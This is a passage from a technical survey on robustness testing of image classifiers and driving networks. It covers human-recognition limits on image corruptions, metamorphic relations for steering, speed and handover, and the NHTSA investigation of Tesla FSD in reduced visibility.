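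After three rounds, the dragonfly appears against a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny planets and perched on a porcelain teacup. Such pictures lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by about 45% and the question-answering accuracy of vision-language models by about 23%. They were difficult even for networks that weren't used to choose them. Sivakumar and colleagues also compared the generated pictures with ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that people selected because networks fail on them. Classifiers scored 27.1% on those photographs and 22.6% on generated pictures of the same classes.

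This method tests only whether the vision model names the object correctly. Unlike the earlier methods, it can't check prediction preservation, because the generated dragonfly isn't the one in the photograph and so there is no pair of pictures to compare. The loss of accuracy is measured relative to real photographs, and part of it may come from the switch to generated ones. Dünkel and colleagues found that ResNet-50 recognised only 68% of the objects in pictures from an ordinary diffusion model with no added weather or style. Adapting the diffusion model to the look of ImageNet raised this to 74%.

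The object detector now serves as the label oracle, but it only checks whether a dragonfly is somewhere in the picture, while the test requires "dragonfly" to be the only correct answer. Each round can add another object, and the search favours pictures that the classifier labels as something else. A classifier that answers "cup" for the dragonfly on the teacup is marked wrong, although a person might well accept that answer.

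## Setting the limit by what people can still recognise

Fog formulas, renderers and generators can all change a picture until nobody can tell what it shows, so each needs a limit. Designers have mostly set this limit by eye. Hu and colleagues base the choice on the principle that if a change doesn't affect a person's decision about a picture, it shouldn't affect the system's decision either.

They argue that a car's vision system takes over a task people already do, so a buyer should expect it to perform at least as well as people. No system can recognise cars however much frost there is, so a requirement without a limit is useless. But a limit at changes too small to see, as in much of the work on norm balls, leaves out nearly all the changes that occur on a winter road. The limit of what people can still recognise lies between these extremes, and a tester can apply it to any system without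 knowing how the system works.

The group first tried to find this range without asking people. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) added random noise to a driving photograph and used a formula, the visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR), to estimate whether people would see it. Under this formula, noise with a variance of up to 0.067 counted as invisible. At a variance of only 0.001, the object detector YOLO v4 mistook a sign for a traffic light, though it also found a car it had previously missed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 means a standard deviation of 0.26, about a quarter of the distance from black to white, which people would very likely notice. In the 2022 work, the group relied on people instead of a formula to set the limit.

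### Choosing the changes from a list of hazards

Before measuring a limit, a tester has to decide which changes matter. Hu and colleagues used a checklist from *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues. HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) is a method engineers use to assess the safety of industrial plants. They divide a system into parts, list the parameters of each part, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to think of what could go wrong.

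Zendel and colleagues applied the method to computer vision by following the light from its sources through a medium, such as air, to the objects, the camera and finally the algorithm. They paired 52 parameters with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. After a year of work, they had 947 meaningful entries. For example, pairing the guide word "more" with the parameter "intensity" of a light source gives a light so strong that it overexposes the objects it falls on.

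Hu and colleagues started with a version of the hazard list that had 1,470 entries. They removed those about the algorithm, the number of cameras and changes over time, because altering a single image can't imitate them. This left 954 entries. They then compared the list with 50 image transformations from ImageNet-C and the image-editing library Albumentations. Forty-five matched a hazard, and 31 of those could vary continuously.

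To save money, they tested only one transformation per hazard entry, eight in all: shifts in the red, green and blue channels (RGB), contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. Choosing transformations this way is easier to defend than using a list that someone thought of, but the entries are broad. The group's online table of matches, *Transformations Collection*, puts frost, snow, fog and frosted glass under the texture of the medium. Frost therefore represented all four, and the experiment gave no limit for snow.

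### A score for visible change

Hu and colleagues put the limit on a score for how much the picture has visibly changed. A limit on the nuisance parameter δ would not work, because the same δ affects different pictures differently. For example, adding 0.3 to every pixel value may reveal a car in a dark photograph but wash one out in a bright photograph.

The score uses Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an established formula for image quality. VIF breaks a picture into patterns of different sizes and positions and treats the eye as a slightly noisy channel. Let s² be the strength of one pattern in the original and n² the noise in the eye. If the change multiplies the pattern by g and adds noise of strength v², then for this pattern alone

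VIF = log(1 + g²s²/(v² + n²)) / log(1 + s²/n²)

The denominator measures the information that a person can extract from the original, and the numerator measures how much of it they can still extract from the changed picture. The full formula sums the numerators and the denominators separately over all patterns, then divides the first sum by the second. With s² = 15 and n² = 1, the denominator is log 16. Adding noise of strength 4 reduces the numerator to log 4, so VIF is 0.5. Doubling the contrast without adding noise raises the numerator to log 61, so VIF is about 1.5.

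The visual-change score is then

Δv(x, x') = 0 if VIF is above 1 or VSNR rates the change as invisible

Δv(x, x') = 1 − VIF otherwise

A score of 0 means that the picture looks the same or better, and a score of 1 means that no visual information is left. On a poster about the work, Hu and colleagues show one picture with increasing frost. The frost is barely noticeable at 0.005 and heavy at 0.71, and at 0.96 people can no longer recognise the object. With a limit t on the score, the transformation set becomes

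S(x) = { G(x, δ) : Δv(x, G(x, δ)) ≤ t }

so the permitted values of δ differ from picture to picture.

### Two thousand people and a fifth of a second

To find t, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and discarded the results of those who failed qualification tests or sanity checks. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". They kept the exposure short to make the comparison with a network fairer.

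The experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and changed ImageNet photographs for each of the eight transformations, and the amounts of change covered the whole range of the score. Five people judged each picture, which gave 40,000 answers on changed pictures and 40,000 on originals. A smaller experiment used four of the transformations on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10.

Each person saw at most one version of a photograph, because remembering the original would have made the changed version easier to recognise. The answers before and after a change therefore come from different people, who sometimes disagree even about identical pictures. Hu and colleagues allow for this by comparing agreement at each score with agreement under the smallest changes, rather than with 100%.

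They calculated the limits in four steps:

1. Sort the pairs by Δv into intervals of equal width between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate the share of correct answers in each interval and fit a smooth curve to reduce random variation.
3. Use a one-sided binomial test to check whether people did significantly worse in the interval than on the originals.
4. Take the score at which the drop becomes significant as the limit t_c for correctness.

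The same procedure gives the limit t_p for predictions, but it uses the share of answers that match those on the original images instead of the share that are correct. Everything below the limit is the human-tolerated range.

| Change | ImageNet t_c | ImageNet t_p | CIFAR-10 t_c | CIFAR-10 t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | | |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
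| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | | |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RGB shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | | |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | | |

Most of these limits are surprisingly high. People could still tell cars from other objects in blurred photographs that had lost up to 98% of their visual information, as measured by VIF. Under colour jitter, they began to make more mistakes at a score of 0.48. Each kind of change needs its own experiment to set a limit, because the score doesn't measure how recognisable an object is.

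The exact values deserve some caution. A significance test finds a drop only if there are enough answers. If people are right 95% of the time on the original images, the test would detect a drop of about 2.3 percentage points with 250 answers in an interval, but about 0.7 points with 2,500. A larger experiment could therefore produce lower limits even if people saw equally well. One interval with unusually many mistakes can also stop the procedure early, although the smoothing makes this less likely. This may have happened with the limit of 0.28 for contrast on ImageNet, because accuracy held until 0.77 and the matching limit on CIFAR-10 was 0.86.

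Hu and colleagues checked the stability of the limits by repeating the analysis on two random subsets, each with 60% of the images. Both subsets gave curves that agreed with the curve for all the images. This is weak evidence, because the full set contains both subsets, so the curves were bound to be similar. Comparing two halves with no images in common would have been a stricter test.

### The two requirements

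Once the limits are set, both requirements become inequalities that a program can check. P is a probability over random photographs and random amounts of change, and O is the label oracle.

Correctness preservation:

P( f(x') = O(x), given Δv(x, x') ≤ t_c ) ≥ P( f(x) = O(x) )

Prediction preservation:

P( f(x') = f(x), given Δv(x, x') ≤ t_p ) ≥ P( f(x') = f(x), given Δv(x, x') ≤ ε )

Here ε is a very small score. For frost on ImageNet photographs, the model must be at least as accurate over all scores up to 0.84 as it is on the originals. Over all scores up to 0.91, it must keep its answer at least as often as it does under the slightest frost.

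Human recognition determines how far an image may be changed, and within that range the model is compared with its own accuracy on unchanged images. A model that recognises 60% of cars in clear photographs passes if it also recognises 60% of them under frost, even if people recognise nearly all of them. This requirement is weaker than the slogan "if a human can see it, so should your system" suggests.

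Both requirements concern averages, so a model can fail badly near the limit and still come close to passing if most of the tests are mild. The result depends on how often each amount of change appears in the tests. Hu and colleagues treat all parameter values as equally likely but acknowledge that this may not suit every use, since heavy snow matters less for a car in the tropics.

The limits are averages too. Frost with a score of 0.8 may leave a car that fills the picture visible but hide one at the end of the street, and both photographs are within the permitted range. The condition O(x') = O(x) holds for most pairs but may fail for some. As with viewpoints and generated pictures, such failures matter mainly in a search for the worst case.

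### Why none of the 13 models passed

To check a model, the program draws 200 batches of 50 photographs, changes each photograph by a random amount within the limit, and compares the accuracy before and after. ResNet50 was correct on 99.53% of the originals and 99.08% of the pictures with Gaussian noise, a gap of 0.0045. The standard deviation of this estimate was 0.0061. To pass with 95% confidence, the model needs

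gap + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0

The left-hand side is 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145, so ResNet50 did not satisfy the requirement. It also failed on predictions, with a gap of 0.0011, a standard deviation of 0.0045 and a total of 0.0085.

Hu and colleagues checked 13 models. At this level of confidence, none met either requirement for any change. The gaps differ greatly in size between the two sources of images.

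| Images | Loss of accuracy, in points | Loss of consistency, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8 to 8.0 | 1.7 to 10.3 |

Some CIFAR-10 models had real problems, including one that fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. On ImageNet, the largest loss of accuracy was about 0.5 percentage points, and several models were slightly more consistent over the whole range than under the smallest changes. These models still failed because the sampling error was larger than the gap.

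ResNet50 could not have passed the noise test. With a standard deviation of 0.0061, its accuracy on noisy pictures would have had to be a full percentage point higher than its accuracy on the originals, or 100.5%. Drawing more batches wouldn't help much, because the standard deviation measures how much batches of 50 differ from one another. Larger batches would reduce it, but a model that is equally accurate on changed and original pictures would still usually fail, because the rule requires evidence that it is no worse. Allowing a loss of, say, half a point would make the requirement possible to meet.

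The burden of proof also differs between people and models. The range of changes extends until a loss of accuracy in people is statistically proven, whereas a model passes only if the tester proves that it has lost no accuracy. The range can therefore include changes that reduce people's accuracy by too little to detect, even though a model is allowed no loss on them.

The study also found that the requirements rank models differently from ImageNet-C and its CIFAR-10 counterpart, whose fixed severities unevenly cover the range of changes that people tolerate. The two most striking examples involve JPEG compression on CIFAR-10, and their numbers are inconsistent. The model RLAT lost 4.8 points of accuracy, so at least 4.8% of its answers must have changed, but the published table lists 97.7% as unchanged. RLATAugMixNoJSD lost 2.8 points, and 6.4% of its answers supposedly changed. But it only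 had to answer whether an image showed a car, and it was wrong on just 0.6% of the originals, so at most about 4% of its answers could have changed.

The same arithmetic shows when prediction preservation adds information. In a two-way choice, every changed answer is either a new error or a corrected one, so

share of changed answers ≤ loss of accuracy + 2 × original error rate

For a model with an original error rate of 0.5%, the two measures can differ by at most one percentage point. When the test has many classes and the model is weaker, a much larger share of answers can change without affecting accuracy.

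### Measuring the whole range

A follow-up study does without the limit. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured accuracy at every level of visual change, from the original picture to complete distortion. They call the average *visually continuous corruption robustness*:

R = average over v from 0 to 1 of P( f(x') = O(x), given Δv(x, x') = v )

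A second version uses f(x') = f(x) instead. On a graph of accuracy against visual change, R is the area under the curve. Every level of change counts equally, however many test pictures have that level. The procedure sorts 50,000 changed pictures into 40 intervals and fits a curve that can only fall as the change increases.

The experiment was also larger. After checks to remove careless answers, it had about 70,000 answers on changed pictures and 50,000 on originals, from 7,718 people. Participants again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, but they chose among 16 categories, and the pictures had 14 kinds of corruption. Shen and colleagues say they compared these answers with those of 21 networks, but their list names 19.

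They summarise the comparison in two numbers. The first is the share of the area under the people's curve that also lies under the model's curve, which is 1 if the model does at least as well as people at every level. The second is the share of the area under the model's curve that lies above the people's curve, which is positive if the model beats people at any level. A single average would hide the difference between a model that is slightly worse than people throughout and one that is worse under light noise but better under heavy noise.

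For Gaussian noise, no network matched people's accuracy over the whole range. Three networks, DINOv2, DeiT-B and ConvNeXt-L-ConvStem, matched people's consistency and were more accurate than people above a score of 0.85, where most of the picture is noise. Across all the corruptions, people's advantage was largest for blur.

The difference was large for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over the full range. The figures for people follow from the published indices. The last column is for the same network after brief further training on about 12,000 pictures with continuously varying amounts of corruption.

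| Corruption | People | ResNet-50 | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 84 | 53 | 69 |
| Frosted glass | 82 | 47 | 65 |
| Frost | 81 | 43 | 58 |

These differences of 31 to 38 points and the half-point gaps in 2022 can both be right, because choosing among 16 categories is harder than telling cars from everything else. The 2022 gaps also compare a model with itself, while the larger differences compare a model with people and include levels of change at which people make mistakes too.

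Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and networks is larger than earlier benchmarks had shown. One reason is that ImageNet-C leaves out much of the range. They divided the score into 40 intervals and counted an interval as covered if it had at least 20 pictures. ImageNet-C covered 59% of the range for brightness, 44% for frost and 33% for motion blur, and it has almost no pictures with Gaussian noise below a score of 0.5. Their own test set covered all of the range for brightness and frost and 97% for motion blur, but only 59% for shot noise. The levels missing from ImageNet-C affected how models compared under Gaussian noise, where a network called SIN did better than its relative SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C but worse over the continuous range.

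The finding that no network matches people applies to the models of 2024 under these corruptions. In a newer study by Li and colleagues, the best networks kept up with the best people, even though the conditions were more favourable to people. The 19 participants sat in a dark room, looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and could earn a bonus for good results. We can no longer safely assume that people set the higher standard, although the study used different distortions and so doesn't show that the gap for blur has closed.

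The follow-up also tested whether human data from one experiment can be used for several corruptions. People's curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, as were those for five kinds of blur, including frosted glass. Shen and colleagues suggest reusing human data within such a group. To check whether two corruptions belong in the same group, they ask people whether two pictures have the same corruption, which takes about five minutes instead of five and a half hours. Most networks, however, did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, so models still need to be tested on each corruption separately.

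These groups don't match the hazard checklist. Frosted glass and frost share a checklist entry, but people's curves for them differ. Defocus blur and motion blur also share an entry, but motion blur isn't in the blur group. So a limit set by testing one transformation per hazard, as in 2022, may not apply to the other transformations under that hazard.

### Changes of position, and other tasks

The visual-change score works for noise, blur, brightness and colour, which alter pixel values without moving anything in the picture. VIF compares each part of the new picture with the same part of the old one. If the camera moves and a car appears 20 pixels further left, the shift registers as lost information, although a person sees the same car. Shen and colleagues state this limitation and leave geometric changes to future work.

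For some geometric changes, researchers have measured the smallest change people notice, rather than the largest change at which they still recognise the object. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) reports that people notice when a natural photograph is rotated by about 3.6 degrees or enlarged by about 3%. They can recognise a car at much larger angles, so using these figures as limits would make the range far too small. Finding the human-tolerated range for rotation would require the same kind of experiment as for frost, with the angle in place of Δv. For viewpoint, the experiment would also have to account for the object's shape.

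Each limit also holds only for the task and source of images it was measured on. For JPEG compression, t_c was 0.94 on ImageNet but 0.60 on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. The task matters because a driver may see that there is a sign behind the frost long before they can tell whether it says 30 or 80. A car maker couldn't use the limit of 0.84 for reading signs, because it came from people deciding whether a picture shows a car.

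Recent work on vision-language models mostly lacks a human limit of this kind. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) increases a mixture of blur, noise, compression and downscaling until the model under test no longer recognises what it did before. This finds each model's own limit, but a person might have failed at the same point or much later. *DistortBench* (2026) includes people, but asked them to name the distortion, not the object. They identified the smoothing left by noise removal in 83% of cases, compared with 26% for the models. The figures for single distortions are rough, because there were only three annotators and 256 pictures for 27 distortions. Noticing that a photograph is too smooth is also weak evidence of being able to recognise what it shows.

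The two requirements don't cover what a model that answers in words should do beyond the limit, where the oracle returns ⊥. A driver who can't see through the windscreen slows down or stops, and a model could similarly decline to answer. In an example from *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), an older version of Claude identified a sharp photograph of a bridge in Kyoto. As the blur increased, it still answered "Kyoto" with 70% confidence at the third severity level, then placed the scene at Lake Como with 75% confidence at the fourth. GPT-4V eventually declined to answer as more noise was added to a picture. Without data on when people stop recognising the picture, nobody can tell whether it declined too early or too late.

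For object detection, the group has extended its own method. A detector has to find an object and name it, so people's limits for naming alone are not enough. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, split its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, into two factors:

precision of detection = precision of locating × precision of naming what it has located

They set a separate requirement for each factor and prove that a detector that meets both also meets the requirement for the whole task. However, a detector can meet the overall requirement without meeting both separate ones. For example, if a detector has factors of 0.90 and 0.80 on clear pictures, and 0.85 and 0.86 under frost, its overall precision rises from 0.72 to 0.73. It meets the overall requirement even though it has become worse at finding objects.

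The split also reduces the number of experiments needed with people, because the limits for locating and naming can be reused for segmentation, where the system also has to outline the object. According to the abstract in the ESEC/FSE 2023 conference programme, the group checked 13 widely used detectors in this way. Two had the same overall score for detecting people (an average precision of 0.39). On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a detector meets a requirement, the first scored 0.77 for locating and 0.84 for naming, and the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. The second might be better for a car that has to brake for anything in its path, even though it is worse at naming objects.

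## Stating how the correct output should follow the input, task by task

Correctness preservation and prediction preservation suit a system that names objects, because an object's name doesn't depend on the weather. A self-driving car also has to steer, brake and decide when to stop driving, and for these tasks the correct output often changes when the picture does. Fog doesn't change the label of a speed limit sign, but a car shouldn't drive at the posted speed in thick fog. Software testers and safety engineers therefore start from a more general rule, which states for each task how the outputs for two related inputs should be related. Label preservation is the special case in which the outputs are labels and should be equal.

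### Testing without correct answers

Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Tsong Chen, Shing Cheung and Siu Ming Yiu described metamorphic testing in 1998 as a way to test programs whose correct output is hard to know. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines a relation by two functions, G, which changes the input, and G', which changes the output. The relation is the equation for equivariance, f(G(x, δ)) = G'(f(x), δ). The paper's example is a program that computes sines. Few people know the sine of 1.3, but sin(−x) = −sin(x) for every x. A tester can run the program on 1.3 and on −1.3, and if the results aren't opposites, at least one is wrong. A relation can also be an inequality, such as "the car should drive more slowly in rain than in the dry".

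A violation proves an error, provided the relation holds for correct outputs. Passing the test proves much less, because even a sine program that returns 0 for every input satisfies sin(−x) = −sin(x). *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) studies this problem in vision-language models that read charts. Redrawing a chart in another style can't expose a model that misreads every version in the same way, but a relation that requires the output to change can. For example, if a tester doubles the height of a bar, the value the model reads should double too.

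### One change, several correct responses

The right relation depends on the task as well as on the change.

| Change | Task | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shifts 20 pixels left | Name the sign | Stays the same |
| | Draw a box around the sign | Box moves 20 pixels left |
| Picture is mirrored | Say whether there is a car | Stays the same |
| | Read an arrow sign | "Turn right" becomes "turn left" |
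| | Choose a steering angle | 5 degrees left becomes 5 degrees right |
| Fog appears | Read the sign | Stays the same while the sign is legible |
| | Choose a speed | Falls |
| | Decide whether to keep driving | May change to handing over control |

Even the geometric relations hold only under certain conditions. Mirroring a picture reverses the steering needed to follow a bend. But a mirrored German road shows traffic driving on the left, so a system that also chooses its lane might be correct to steer across the road.

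*TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of relation to test networks that find traffic lights and report their colour. Rain, snow, fog, lens flare and camera faults should leave the output unchanged. Five other edits should change it. For example, if the program moves a light, the box should move too, and if it turns a red light green, the reported state should change. To keep the colour edit consistent with the rules of the road, the program turns the light upside down so that the red lamp stays at the top, and it recolours all the red and green lights in a picture together so that lights for the same direction still match.

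Two boxes rarely match to the pixel, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Lu and colleagues divide the area two boxes share by the area they cover together, and count a match if the ratio exceeds a threshold. They average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. If a box drifts 5 pixels sideways, the ratio for a distant traffic light 20 pixels wide is 15/25 = 0.6, which exceeds only two of the ten thresholds. For a nearby car 200 pixels wide, the same drift gives 195/205 = 0.951, which exceeds all ten.

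On average across the experiments, the altered pictures lowered the four networks' detection scores by 39.8%. Lu and colleagues calculated these scores by applying the existing human labels to the altered pictures, so this test did use correct answers. They judged 27.9% of the altered pictures unnatural but found that these had little effect on the results.

### Steering under synthetic weather

The best-known early tests of driving networks covered only steering. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested three networks from a public contest run by Udacity, all of which computed a steering angle from camera pictures. They altered the pictures with nine kinds of change, including brightness, blur, small rotations, rain and fog. They also searched for combinations of changes that activated as many of a network's neurons as possible, hoping to exercise more of its behaviour.

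The simplest relation is that the steering angle should stay the same. But a car can safely steer a little differently, so a strict test would raise many false alarms. Tian and colleagues accept an angle θ' for the altered picture if

(θ' − θ\*)² ≤ λ·M

Here θ\* is the human label for the original picture, M is the network's mean squared error on unaltered pictures, and λ is a number the tester chooses. An angle of 1 stands for 25 degrees, the car's maximum. The network Chauffeur had an M of 0.06, so with λ = 5 it could deviate by √0.3 = 0.55, or about 14 degrees. Epoch, with an M of 0.10, could deviate by almost 18 degrees, so the test was easier for the less accurate network. The formula also requires a human label for every original picture, and the main advantage of metamorphic testing is that it doesn't need such labels.

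With λ = 5, the test found 6,339 violations.

| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Combinations found by the search | 89 | 65 | 666 |

Almost two thirds of the violations came from one network in fog. Tian and colleagues inspected the reported errors and classed 130 of them, about 2%, as false alarms. The rate is low, but they were judging their own tool, and such a generous tolerance leaves few borderline cases. With the other settings unchanged, the number of violations falls from 39,690 at λ = 1 to 3,464 at λ = 10.

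For the simple changes, Tian and colleagues also discarded any setting that moved a network's average error by more than 0.03. This was reasonable, because after a 30-degree rotation nobody can tell what the right steering angle is without looking at the picture. But the average error can also be high because the network fails on nearly every picture even though the right answer hasn't changed. The filter can't distinguish these cases, so it may have removed some of the worst failures.

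Zhang and colleagues thought the fog and rain in DeepTest looked too artificial to show whether an error came from the network or the test. For DeepRoad, they trained an image generator on sunny driving pictures and on YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain. Their relation compares the network's steering angles for the original and generated pictures, so it needs no labels. The table gives the number of pictures for which the two angles differed by more than 10 degrees and by more than 40 degrees.

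| Network | Snow, 10° | Snow, 40° | Rain, 10° | Rain, 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's results in rain are odd because every one of its 5,279 deviations exceeded 40 degrees. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn was unstable because it has no memory of earlier pictures. Another possible explanation is that the generator redrew each frame separately. Autumn begins by measuring motion between frames, so small differences in the generated rain could have looked like motion. In that case, many of the violations would be faults of the test. Zhang and colleagues published no count of false alarms that could settle the question.

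Neither of these older experiments checked speed, so a car that entered a fog bank at full speed would have passed either test if it kept steering straight.

### Relations taken from traffic rules

Newer tests also check speed. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) requires a car to slow down when day turns to night, when rain begins or when a pedestrian appears ahead.

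Until recently, testers wrote such relations by hand. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to derive them from 110 traffic rules, 38 German and 72 Californian. Each relation has three parts: a type of road, a change and the expected behaviour. One relation is that if a red light appears as the car approaches an intersection, the car should slow down. A vision-language model then describes a recorded scene, and another program uses the description to choose a relation that fits. Image generators edit the scene, and a video model turns the result into a short clip.

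The six driving networks that Liang and colleagues tested violated the relations in 9.1% to 27.8% of the tests, depending on the network and the country. With nine relations written by experts, the range was 4.9% to 16.3%. Only 40.7% of the generated German tests and 47.9% of the Californian ones passed a set of automatic checks. The rest were unusable, mostly because the requested change didn't show up properly in the picture.

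To find out whether a violation meant unsafe driving, Liang and colleagues showed 118 pairs of clips to 15 licensed drivers. The drivers judged whether the network's speed and steering were reasonable after the change.

| Drivers' judgement | Relation violated | Relation satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable | 29.3% | 19.0% |
| Reasonable | 14.8% | 36.9% |

The relations gave the same verdict as the drivers in 66.2% of cases, but about 50% would match by chance, given how often each judged a case unreasonable. Liang and colleagues report false positives as 14.8% of all cases. Since the relations flagged 44.1% of cases, about one alarm in three was false by the drivers' standard. The relations also missed 39% of the cases that the drivers found unreasonable. The drivers' judgments are an imperfect standard, since the drivers agreed with each other only moderately well.

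In one of the disagreements, snow appeared in the clip and the network kept its speed. This violated the relation, but the drivers considered the speed safe. In another, a red light appeared and the network slowed down, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected the car to stop.

### The conditions a system is built for

No driving relation can hold for every amount of snow or fog. Engineers limit the range by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system should work. It can specify road types, speeds, times of day and weather. The developer usually proposes the domain, and a regulator may have to approve it.

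The domain determines which values of the nuisance parameter δ a tester must include. If a delivery robot operates only in a city without snow, its developer needn't show that it can read snowy signs. The human-tolerated range of Hu and colleagues depends instead on what people can recognise. A developer can exclude light snow from the domain even though any driver could handle it, and can include darkness in which people see almost nothing if the system has a sensor that works there.

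Outside the domain, the required output changes. With D for the permitted values of δ, the relation has two parts:

- If δ is in D, the system should go on driving correctly, more slowly if necessary.
- If δ is outside D, the system should warn the driver, hand over control or bring the car to a safe stop.

The second part requires a system to recognise that its own view has become unreliable, possibly using the same cameras that the fog is obscuring. A car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres per second, so if fog hides everything beyond 60 metres, a stopped lorry comes into view two seconds before the car reaches it. A warning at that moment satisfies a relation that requires only a warning, but it gives the driver little chance to brake. A useful relation therefore has to include a time limit.

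### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A US investigation concerns this second part of the relation. In October 2024, NHTSA, the national road-safety regulator, began examining crashes of Tesla cars in poor visibility while a system called Full Self-Driving (FSD) was in use. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision and relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated.

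NHTSA closed the first phase of its investigation on 18 March 2026 and moved to a more detailed stage, called an engineering analysis. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency identified nine crashes in the first phase, one of them fatal. The new phase covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA planned to analyse six more incidents.

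NHTSA alleges that the system fails to detect when the cameras' view is degraded and to warn the driver appropriately; it didn't expect the cameras to see through everything. Its analysis will assess whether drivers get enough time to respond. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents.

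The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. Much of the letter in effect asks for the missing relation. NHTSA asks in which conditions FSD stays engaged, in which it hands over control, and which it can't recognise. It also asks how long FSD takes to detect an obstruction after it first appears, and how much time passes between an alert and the handover. Finally, it asks for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare.

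According to the letter, a condition doesn't necessarily count as reduced visibility if the car can deal with it, as it can with ordinary rain by using wipers or with darkness by using headlights. Airborne dust or glare counts if it prevents the system from classifying objects or the path ahead.

Tesla's public statements make it hard to tell where the domain of FSD ends. In its letter, NHTSA quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and one by the company that it "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether such statements match what the system can do. Taken literally, the statements put every density of fog in the set D, so a tester would have to require correct driving even where no camera can see the road, and could never accept the handover as the right output.

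### Who justifies the relation

In metamorphic testing, the tester judges a rule instead of each picture, and critics can object that the rule is no easier to justify. Some published rules are doubtful. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* requires a car avoiding an obstacle to keep the same steering angle if its speed changes. But at a higher speed the same angle pushes the car sideways harder, so a good driver might well steer less. Other rules are too vague to check. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) includes a rule generated by ChatGPT that noise in a car's parking sensors should "predictably degrade" its parking, which a program can't test until someone specifies by how much.

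A sound relation can also fail because the program altered the input badly. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 967 violations by language models on text tasks. Only 62% were real faults, and badly altered inputs were the most common cause of the false alarms.

The tolerance needs its own justification, because it affects which faults a test finds as well as how many. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) searched for combinations of image changes that alter the output of models such as CLIP. At a tolerance of 1%, scaling the image alone caused 8.5% of the violations found in CLIP. At 3%, the share fell to 2.5%. At 5%, no single change caused a violation by itself, so a tester who chose that tolerance would conclude that CLIP fails only under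 combined changes.

For driving, the margin often has no natural value. Traffic rules may tell drivers to slow down in snow without saying by how much. Liang and colleagues derive their margin from how widely the predictions of the six networks vary, so adding a seventh network could turn a pass into a violation. A margin based on braking distance would be easier to defend because it would depend on the road and the car instead of on the other networks in the test.

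These objections are weaker for relations that follow from geometry. A box should move with the picture, which doesn't need a panel of drivers to confirm, and the tolerance only has to cover a few pixels. The relations about speed and handing over control matter most for safety and are the hardest to justify. In the study of language models, tests with human labels found more faults overall than metamorphic tests, though the metamorphic tests found some that the labeled tests missed.

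With metamorphic testing, people can review a rule once and apply it to any number of pictures. Under one of Liang and colleagues' rules, a car should slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears. An expert who reviewed the rule objected that a car already driving at 40 km/h has no reason to slow down. Restricting the rule to scenes where the car is driving faster than 50 km/h corrects every test generated from it.

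## Testing on unaltered photographs, and whether transformed images predict the result

Tests based on formulas, renderers, generators or driving rules all require somebody to decide in advance what will change. On a new model of car, the camera might sit slightly higher, its software might compress images differently, and the images might show newer lorries and more faded signs. Few testers would write a transformation G for any of these changes, but a network may be sensitive to all of them.

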